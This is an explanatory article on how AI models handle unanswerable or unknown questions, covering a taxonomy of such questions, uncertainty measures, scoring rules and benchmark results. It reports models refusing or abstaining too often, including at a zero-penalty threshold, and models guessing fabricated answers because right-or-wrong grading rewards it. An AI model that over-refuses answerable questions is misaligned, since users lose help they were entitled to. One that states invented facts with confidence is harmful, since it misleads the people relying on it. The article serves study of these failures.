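# How AI models should answer questions whose answers do not exist yet or cannot be known

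## The four kinds of question and the terms needed to discuss them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by generating text. They can generate a fluent answer whether or not they have any basis for it, so their developers have to decide what a model should do when it lacks the answer. The right reply depends a good deal on why the answer is missing. Suppose that in December 2026 someone puts these five questions to one model:

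1. What population did the 1871 census give for a certain small village in Norfolk?
2. Which party won the US House of Representatives in November 2026?
3. Who will win the US presidency in 2028?
4. How many birds were in flight, worldwide, at noon London time on 1 June 1500?
5. What did a certain dentist in Leeds, a private person whom the user names, eat this morning?

The model could truthfully answer "I don't know" to all five questions. For the dentist's breakfast, that is a nearly perfect answer. For the 2028 election, it leaves out a useful estimate, since polls and past elections support at least rough probabilities. For the November 2026 election, it leaves out the most useful thing the model could say, which is that the result exists and can be found in any newspaper.

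### How a model comes to produce an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation starts over. The probability of a whole reply, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out, is therefore a product:

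P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Some decoding procedures always take the most likely token. Others pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. No step in this loop checks the answer against the facts. The model can give a population figure for the Norfolk village as fluently as it names the capital of France, and whether the figure is right depends on what the model learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

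Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of when models decline to answer, describes the usual post-training sequence as training on example responses, then optimisation on human feedback and, more recently, rewards for answers that a program can check.

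A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives June 2026 as the cutoff for its current models. A model's cutoff is already in the past on its first day of use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model came out on 9 June 2026 with a cutoff in January. A post-cutoff event, for a given model, is anything that happens after its cutoff.

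Information can also reach a model after training. The developer can put instructions in the system prompt, which comes before the user's first message. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt stating that the model's knowledge dated from December 2023 and that it had no internet access. The user can supply facts in conversation. Many models also now have a search tool, which fetches web pages while the model is composing its reply. In an experiment on unpredictable questions, reported in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) offered models a search tool with a warning that it "cannot return information about events that have not yet happened". Much of the sorting below depends on this limit.

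To abstain is to decline to give a definite answer. To hedge is to give an answer while stating doubt about it. Researchers draw the line between the two in different places. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstention, and their automatic judge accepts an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the cutoff. Such an answer is more naturally called a hedge, and separate terms are useful because a user can act on a hedged answer but can do little with a refusal. Over-abstention means abstaining when the model had a useful, well-supported answer to give. A forecast is a probability, or a range with probabilities, for an outcome that is not yet settled. A question resolves when events settle its outcome under rules fixed in advance. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence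 turn out to be true.

### Three tests

Three tests separate the five questions: whether the fact exists now, whether anyone could find it out, however much effort they made, and whether this model could find it out from its parameters, the conversation and its tools. The table assumes a model with a cutoff in June 2026, no search tool, and no memory of the Norfolk figure.

| Question | Does the fact exist now? | Could anyone find it out? | Could this model? | Kind |
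|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village census | Yes | Yes, whoever consults the record | No | Unknown to the model |
| November 2026 election | Yes | Yes, whoever reads the news | No | Unknown to the model |
| 2028 presidency | No | Not yet | No | About the future |
| Birds in 1500 | Yes | No | No | Unknowable in principle |
| Dentist's breakfast | Yes | Only the dentist and a few others | No | Private fact |

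A question is *unknown to the model* when anyone who does the work could find the answer, but the model currently can't. It is *about the future* when the events that would settle it have not happened yet. Philosophers disagree over whether a statement about the 2028 election is already true or false, but for this classification it is enough that the vote has not taken place. A question is *unknowable in principle* when the answer exists but no effort could recover it. For example, the number of birds in the air at a given moment in 1500 left no trace. A question concerns a *private fact* when only one person or a few people know the answer and no public record contains it.

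The second test should cover who can find out the answer, as well as whether anyone can. A bare yes or no would put the dentist's breakfast in the same category as the census, because somebody can find out both. But anyone with access to the archive can look up the village, while only the dentist or someone who was at the table can tell you about the breakfast.

The November 2026 election is the easiest of the five to misclassify. The votes have been counted and the result is public, but everything the model learned about the election dates from before June 2026 and so consists of candidacies, polls and predictions. On that evidence, it looks just like the 2028 election. A model that treats the 2026 election as undecided will offer a forecast, or explain that nobody can know, when one search would give the result. For 2028, a search can return only polls and betting odds.

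A question's tense is a poor guide to whether it can be answered now. "Will 2028 be a leap year?" is in the future tense, but anyone can work out the answer from the calendar. "Which city will host the 2032 Summer Olympics?" has had a public answer since 2021, when the organisers chose Brisbane, while no host has been chosen for the 2050 Games. Aggarwal encountered this problem while building a test. In three sets of questions, the word "will" appeared in every unknowable item and in none of the answerable ones, so a model could have scored perfectly by declining every question that contained it. Aggarwal had to add a set with answerable questions in the future tense to rule out this shortcut.

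The outcome of the third test depends on the model's tools. A model with a search tool should look up the result of the November election and then answer. The village figure may be harder to find. If it survives only on paper in a county archive, a web search won't find it, though a visitor to the archive could in an afternoon.

Unsolved problems are hard to classify because a question nobody has answered may still be answerable. *UQ* (2025) collects 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from mathematics to history. One user wants the name of a specification language that IBM used internally in the 1980s, which some retired engineer presumably remembers. By the tests, this question belongs with the things unknown to the model, even though everyone who has tried to answer it has failed too. The same goes for open problems in mathematics, where the classification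 makes a large practical difference because a model may be able to work out the answer. Liang and colleagues mention counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-open problem in algebra, among the things researchers have found with language models. A model that treats every open problem as unknowable will give up on some that it could solve.

Finally, the tests assume that the question makes sense. "What is five divided by zero?" fails the first test, and no future event will give it an answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) classes such cases as structural impossibility, separate from questions whose answer is missing from the supplied evidence and questions that rest on a false premise. The sensible reply to a question that doesn't make sense is to point out the fault, which is a different skill from judging what one knows.

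### How earlier classifications divide the ground

Most earlier classifications come from people building test sets, and they reflect that purpose. For *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to write questions without definitive answers and to explain why each had none. Their Known-Unknown Questions dataset holds 3,437 of these questions in six categories, along with a similar number of answerable questions from existing quiz collections.

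| Category | Questions | Example | Under the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future unknown | 659 | The top-performing stock in ten years | About the future |
| Unsolved problem | 437 | Whether one physics theory can explain everything | Undiscovered, or unknowable in principle |
| Controversial | 676 | How to describe happiness | Outside: no single fact |
| False assumption | 520 | Who would host the Olympics "if Detroit hadn't been elected" | Outside: faulty premise |
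| Counterfactual | 568 | What if the US had lost its war of independence | Outside: no event will settle it |
| Ambiguous | 577 | The exact weight of a watermelon | Outside: which watermelon? |

About two thirds of the dataset therefore concerns opinion, hypotheticals or defects in the question. The unsolved-problem category covers both science and history, so it includes conjectures that someone may prove next year and details of the past for which no evidence survives, even though the two call for different replies. Post-cutoff events and private facts have no category because Amayuelas and colleagues wanted questions that people in general cannot answer, and somebody can answer the questions about the November election and the dentist's breakfast.

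Two works from 2024 do consider what an individual model knows. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, distinguish questions that have an answer "but a specific model may not know" from questions that are objectively unanswerable. They study only the unanswerable ones, which they class as incomplete, futuristic, incorrect or ambiguous. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) draws a similar distinction more formally. Knowledge is "model-specific unknown" if one model's parameters lack it, and "model-agnostic unknown" if no human has it either. This is the closest precedent for the scheme above, but both categories are too broad. The 2028 election, an unproved conjecture and the birds of 1500 are all model-agnostic unknowns, although only the election will be settled on a known date and only the question about the birds has no hope of an answer.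 The census and the breakfast are presumably both model-specific unknowns.

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets, including Known-Unknown Questions, and sorted them into six scenarios in which a model should abstain: answer unknown, false premise, stale, subjective, underspecified context and underspecified intent. They say the list is not exhaustive and the scenarios overlap. "Stale" is a real addition because it covers events after pretraining. To find stale questions, they compared the October and December 2024 versions of a question set about current affairs and marked a question for abstention if its answer had changed. This label holds only for a model that cannot search, since abstaining on those questions with a search tool would be over-abstention.

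"Answer unknown" covers any question that has no documented and commonly agreed answer and would stay unanswerable even if the user gave further details. The benchmark puts both the future and the unsolved categories of the older dataset here, so the questions about the 2028 election and the birds are again grouped together. The question about the dentist's breakfast fits badly because, although it has no documented answer, one further detail from the dentist would settle it.

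### Lack of knowledge and chance

Statisticians have an older pair of terms for part of this. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) traces the words to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice. More information is usually said to reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), gives the example of a weather forecaster. If she is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty is roughly aleatoric. If her best estimate is 20% but she has too little data to trust it, her uncertainty is epistemic.

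The textbook formula splits total uncertainty about an outcome *y*, measured as entropy, into two terms:

H(*y*) = E[H(*y* | θ)] + I(*y*; θ)

Here θ stands for whatever governs the process. The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty, the average uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew θ. The second is the epistemic uncertainty, the amount that learning θ would remove. If we know a coin is fair, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If we know only that a coin has either two heads or two tails, the total is again one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

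Aggarwal applies this distinction to questions put to models. An epistemically unanswerable question becomes answerable once someone supplies the missing fact, whereas no tool can settle whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The distinction works well as a first approximation, and it matches the difference between the November 2026 election and the 2028 election.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty becomes less clear on inspection, as the coin toss shows. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin flip as its model case of chance, arguing that no extra context or training could improve on 50%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue the opposite: someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the landing better than chance, so the uncertainty would become epistemic. Both are right, given what each allows the predictor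 to measure. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the distinction is a modelling decision and "not a property of the world". That goes a little too far. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, accept the point for dice but note that in standard quantum mechanics radioactive decay is random by physical law, and no richer model makes it predictable. Few questions put to chatbots are of this kind, however, and for ordinary questions the classification depends mostly on how the problem is modelled.

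*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the complaint formally. Its central example amounts to a machine with two buttons. The first button gives the result of a new fair coin flip at every press. The second always gives the same digit, 0 or 1, which the maker chose by a single coin toss and kept secret. All the training data come from the first button, and the task is to predict the second. More presses of the first button give no information about the secret digit, so the uncertainty stays at exactly one bit, but one press of the second button removes it. This uncertainty is wholly epistemic by the formula above, but not epistemic at all by the common definition, which counts only the part that vanishes with more training data. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the permitted ways of collecting data.

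The November 2026 election is much like the second button. If a developer doubled the model's training text from before June 2026, the model would still lack the result, but one front page from the week after the vote would supply it.

The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is especially unstable for chatbots, because they can gather new evidence in mid-conversation. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that whatever a model cannot infer from the conversation so far looks irreducible, but looks reducible once the model may ask the user a question or run a search. They also find that specialists disagree about very simple cases, such as a coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed. Specialists who measure epistemic uncertainty by how far the candidate explanations disagree call it maximal, while those who measure it by how many candidates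 remain call it nearly minimal, since there are only two. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) would replace the dichotomy with an analysis that starts from the decision at hand and the cost of error. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as a rough signal of intent, provided that writers say exactly what they mean by them.

The distinction between chance and lack of knowledge has a more basic problem as a way to sort questions. The number of birds in 1500 is already fixed, so our uncertainty about it is lack of knowledge, yet no data that anyone could now collect would give the count. Lack of knowledge is usually described as the reducible part of uncertainty, and that description doesn't fit this case. The distinction also fails to separate the census question from the breakfast question, since in both cases we lack knowledge that one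 look at the right source would provide. The three tests separate these questions by who could find the answer, and with what.

The answers to the tests also change over time. Tonight, what the dentist will have for breakfast tomorrow is a question about the future, and if the dentist has porridge four days in five, 80% on porridge is a reasonable forecast. By nine in the morning, the answer is a private fact. If the dentist posts a photograph of the bowl, the answer becomes public and is merely unknown to any model that cannot search for the post. If nobody photographs the breakfast, writes it down or mentions it, the dentist will have forgotten it by spring, and the answer will be impossible to recover, as with the question about the birds of 1500.

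## When to answer and when to say "I don't know"

Suppose a model does have a hazy memory of the Norfolk village, and the figure it would give for the 1871 census has a 60% chance of being right. Whether it should give the figure depends on how much a wrong one would harm the person asking. We can make this rule exact with a simple marking scheme.

### The threshold rule

Choose a number *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

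*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*

Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the confidence threshold. At *t* = 0.75, the 60% answer has an expected score of −0.15, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 90% chance of being right would have an expected score of +0.15.

Dividing all the scores by 1 − *t* only changes the units, so the best choice stays the same. A correct answer then earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9.

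The threshold should come from the stakes. Let a right answer be worth *B* to the user and a wrong one cost *C*, both measured against a bare "I don't know". Answering pays when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

In a pub quiz with no penalty for errors, *C* is 0 and any guess is worth making. If the user is only curious about the village, and a wrong figure would do about as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.5 and the model should give its 60% answer. If the figure is going into a printed local history, and a wrong one would do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 0.9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by comparing an invented expansion of an acronym with an invented load limit for a lift.

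A good "I don't know" often has some value *A* of its own, for example when the model adds that the county archive holds the returns. The threshold for answering then rises to (*A* + *C*)/(*B* + *C*). With *B* and *C* both at 1 and *A* at 0.4, it goes from 0.5 to 0.7, so the referral is now better than the 60% guess. The model can also give a vaguer answer. "A few hundred people" is more likely to be right than an exact count (higher *p*) but less useful (lower *B*), so the model has to compare the two wordings.

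All of this assumes that *p* is known, but in practice *p* is hard to estimate. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) score a model by this rule and point out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its own chance of success. They trained a separate component to select which of the model's answers to release. It helped on one set of trivia questions, but on a second set it still scored below a system that always abstains.

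### Marking a stated probability

The threshold rule works badly for questions like who will win the 2028 election. With a threshold of 75%, a model that gives one party a 60% chance must abstain, even though the user wanted that estimate. For such questions, it makes more sense to score the probability itself.

The Brier score does this. If the stated probability is *f*, and the outcome *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (*f* − *o*)², and lower is better. Suppose the true probability is *q*. The expected score is then

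*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster has no control over the second term. The first is zero only when *f* equals *q*, so honest reporting is the single best policy, and that makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. With a true probability of 0.7:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
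| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |

Many natural-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the score were the distance between *f* and *o*, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but 0.30 for claiming certainty with a forecast of 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

The Brier score and the threshold rule are closely related, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show. Imagine one reader for every threshold between 0 and 1, each of whom acts on the model's answer only if its stated confidence *f* exceeds their own threshold. Let *o* now be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reader who acts gets *o* − *t*, and summing over all the readers who act gives

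∫₀ᶠ (*o* − *t*) d*t* = *fo* − *f*²/2

Twice this equals *o* − (*f* − *o*)², a point for being right minus the Brier score. So when the user's stakes are unknown, a model can give its answer with an honest probability and leave the threshold to the user. This works only if users take the probability seriously. Kalai and colleagues think it may be better to withhold very doubtful answers, because some people disregard low-confidence warnings.

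### Calibration, and two meanings of "50%"

An average Brier score mixes several things together, and a standard formula from meteorology separates them:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error and resolution are computed from forecasts grouped by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and the base rate, which is how often events happened across all the questions. It measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. The uncertainty term is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate.

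Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, computed the terms for Claude Opus models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, calibration error was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. A forecaster who gave the base rate for every question would have scored about 0.215. Most of the models' score therefore reflects how evenly the outcomes were split, and their forecasts were only a small improvement on the base rate.

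Good forecasts can cancel the uncertainty term, although no forecast can change it, so the common description of the term as "irreducible" can mislead. Over a thousand tosses of a fair coin, someone who says "50% heads" before every toss has a calibration error of about 0, a resolution of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who looks at each coin after it lands and says 0% or 100% has a calibration error of 0, a resolution of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.

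If we replace the tosses with a thousand yes-or-no questions about old census returns, half of which have the answer "yes", a model that replies "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated and again scores 0.25. But it tells the user nothing beyond the base rate. Kalai and colleagues note that even a model that always answers wrongly has no calibration error if it gives each answer 0% confidence.

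The reply "50%" means different things in the two cases. For a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow, it is a complete answer, and an expert with a year to prepare would give the same one. For the question of whether the Norfolk village had more people in 1871 than in 1861, it means the model doesn't know something that was settled long ago. The Brier score can't distinguish these replies, and neither can the model's token probabilities, which may split evenly between "heads" and "tails" or between "more" and "fewer". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists models' lack of any mechanism for distinguishing ignorance from inherent uncertainty as one source of their overconfidence.

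A user who must bet immediately can treat the two replies alike, but one with five minutes to spare would benefit from checking the census tables and not from researching the coin. So the reply should make clear whether the answer already exists, what the probability is based on and what would change it. For the coin, a model could reply, "The probability is 50%, and nothing you could look up before the toss would improve that estimate." For the village, it could reply, "The answer is in the published census tables, but I don't have the figures. I say 50% only because I can't tell which answer is right." A forecast for 2028 is uncertain partly because of events that haven't happened yet and partly because of polls the model hasn't seen, and a good reply would mention both.

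### Does marking teach models to guess?

If abstaining is so often the better choice, it needs explaining why models guess so much. The best-known explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, which they revised for publication in *Nature* in April 2026. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. After pretraining, a model lacks some facts and generates plausible errors in their place.
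2. The most influential tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".
3. Under that marking, guessing has a better expected score than abstaining.
4. Developers use these scores to decide which methods and models to keep.
5. So development favours models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues prove the claim about pretraining. Any language model can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, and they show that the rate at which it generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements. The worst case is facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the facts of one such type appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of the facts of that type wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities match its training text, which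 is the goal of pretraining. Errors are still avoidable in a finished product, since a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make any.

The claim about tests rests on a survey of ten prominent benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and the wording of its rubric suggests that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer with factual errors. The survey dates from mid-2025, and practice has begun to change. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each error and so sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5.

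Right-or-wrong marking is the threshold rule with *t* = 0, so guessing wins. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, abstaining scores 0, and *p* is nearly always above 0. Even for the birds of 1500, an invented number has a minute chance of being right. Better models won't remove the problem by approaching 100% accuracy, Kalai and colleagues argue, because some questions will remain unanswerable and the marking will still favour a guess on those.

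They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model first with the plain question and then with an added instruction to make its best guess, because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
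| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes more than three times as many errors. Its lead in accuracy disappears when both models guess, so the lead came from its willingness to guess, not from knowing more. Under the threshold rule, GPT-5-mini scores higher on the plain questions at any threshold above about 8%. But only 43% of the answers it chose to give were right, so at a threshold of 50% it would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

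The fourth premise, that developers follow the scores, is the weakest. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it although its caution lowered its accuracy on this test. The direct test would be to train the same model under two marking schemes and compare the results, which the researchers did not do. Research on the rewards used in training provides better evidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that rewarding only correctness often damages calibration and increases wrong answers in other subject areas. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Right-or-wrong marking therefore seems to encourage guessing, but how much of today's guessing it explains is unknown.

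They propose adding a sentence to each question in existing benchmarks that states the penalty for errors, so that the same model could guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when they do. Wu and colleagues trained a small model (4 billion parameters) this way, varying the threshold at random and stating it in every prompt. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even when the threshold was 0.

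Larger models do abstain more when the stated threshold is higher. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues found this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using thresholds from 0 to 0.9. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard looks harmful under ordinary marking, because it cut Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%. But with a stated penalty of one point per error, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models also had lower accuracy but higher penalized scores with the safeguard. When the stated penalty was zero, the researchers used a different safeguard, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains, and it also improved scores.

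The same experiment shows that stating a penalty has limits. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering. They had been told the threshold for answering but misjudged whether they met it. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that a scheme with only right, wrong and abstain leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

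### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists its entry "Express uncertainty" at guideline level. Users and developers can override defaults at that level, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Kalai and colleagues summarise the December 2025 edition as ranking a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) state that in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

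The ranking is consistent with the threshold rule for every threshold *t* strictly between 0 and 1, because the rule's three scores, 1 − *t*, 0 and −*t*, always fall in that order. It therefore excludes only right-or-wrong marking, which treats no answer and a wrong answer alike. A model can follow the ranking whether it answers at 10% confidence or waits for 95%. Kalai and colleagues rightly call the ranking vague, but a single fixed threshold would be worse, since the right threshold for a pub quiz is wrong for a medicine dose. Letting users override the default helps, because someone who asks for a best guess has in effect set the threshold to 0.

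Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence. In the threshold rule, this requirement concerns *p* but does not set *t*. A model could meet it by giving the village figure and adding that it is 60% sure, whether the user is just curious or about to publish the figure. But the requirement also applies naturally to the 2028 election, where OpenAI's ranking doesn't help because a 60% forecast is neither correct nor wrong, and a model that gives one has not declined to answer.

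## Facts that exist but that the model lacks

The threshold rule takes the probability of being right as given, but a model has to estimate it. In the village census example, the model may lack the figure and may also fail to recognize that it lacks it.

A fact that anyone could look up or work out can be unknown to a model in three ways.

The fact may never have been in the training data. If the village's return survives only on paper, more training on web text won't supply the fact. Events after the training cutoff are also missing from the data, though they raise problems with dates as well.

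A model may not retain a fact that was in its training data. A figure that appears only once, in a scanned table, may leave no usable trace in the parameters. The lower bound on errors that Kalai and colleagues proved concerns facts that appear only once.

Finally, the model may have retained the fact but fail to retrieve it. It might give a minor poet's birthplace when asked about the poet, yet fail to name the poet when asked who came from that town. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, count a fact as part of a model's knowledge if at least one prompt can get the model to state it. In their experiments, they use a stricter standard and test whether the model answers correctly when it always picks the most likely next token. A fact that meets only the looser standard is retained but not retrieved.

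All three cases can produce the same wrong answer, but they have different remedies. If the model has retained the fact, rewording the question or letting the model reason at length may recover it. Otherwise, someone has to supply the fact or the model has to look it up.

### How a model recognises a gap

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, handles familiar and unfamiliar names. The analysis uses features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up.

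Researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. A user's question activates features that lead to a "can't answer" reply, and these stay active unless a familiar name activates other features, for known entities and known answers, that suppress them. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognize, the model said he played chess.

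This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The researchers think the name was familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model had no title to give. If so, invented answers should be most common for half-familiar subjects. A model would be more likely to make up a population for a Norfolk village that appeared often in its training data than for one that never appeared there. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers say their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

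Later work found that the internal signal in small models is only a rough guide to what they can answer. Chen and colleagues ask a model whether it can answer a question, yes or no, and measure the probability of "yes" before it generates anything. They do this at many points inside the network and take a weighted average. With a model of 3.8 billion parameters and a set of trivia questions, a question the model could answer scored higher than one it couldn't about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On school mathematics problems, a reading from the final layer alone reached only 53%. In a larger model, the point that best separated solvable from unsolvable problems was before the final layer, so some of the signal may be lost before the output.

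### What EHQ-3000 measured

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) introduces a broader test based only on what models say. The test's measure, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ), is computed from 3,000 questions, 750 in each of four groups.

| Group | What the questions ask about | Plain answers that were right, as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|
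| Invented entities | People, organisations, places, concepts and works that do not exist | 0%, by design |
| Post-cutoff events | Sourced claims that became true after the models' cutoffs | 4.8% |
| Obscure true facts | Little-known facts with a source | 23.6% |
| Removed values | A made-up document with the answer blanked out | 0%, by design |

Only the obscure facts exactly fit the definition of "unknown to the model". A question about an invented botanist's discoveries instead rests on a false premise, although a model that doesn't recognise the name can't tell that the botanist is invented.

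The researchers ran fourteen models in August 2026 without search or other tools. They also rejected any reply for which the provider reported hidden reasoning, which excluded some newer models whose reasoning can't be switched off. A program then sorted the replies into abstentions, hedges, plain right answers and plain wrong answers, where "plain" means stated without qualification. Three sub-scores follow:

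- Restraint (weight 0.30) is the share of replies that abstain or hedge.
- Avoidance of falsehood (weight 0.45) is 1 minus the share of plain wrong answers.
- Calibration (weight 0.25) is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It covers plain answers only, grouped into ten bands by confidence.

The researchers chose these weights because they judged that an unqualified falsehood does the most harm. Leaving calibration aside, an abstention or a hedge scores 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75, a plain right answer scores 0.45 and a plain wrong answer scores 0. A model therefore scores lower for correctly stating an obscure fact than for abstaining, whereas OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining on everything would maximise the first two sub-scores, and say that anyone choosing a model should also test it on answerable questions.

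| Model | Restraint | Avoiding falsehood | Calibration | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
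| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Nova Pro | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Nova Micro | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Restraint and calibration do not always go together. GPT-5.4-mini rarely holds back, but its stated confidence is the second most accurate in the panel, so a user could at least tell which of its answers to check. Claude 3 Haiku holds back on most questions, and when it does answer, its confidence is a poor guide. The researchers could compare an older and a newer model in four model families. The newer model scored higher in all four, by 0.05 on average, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

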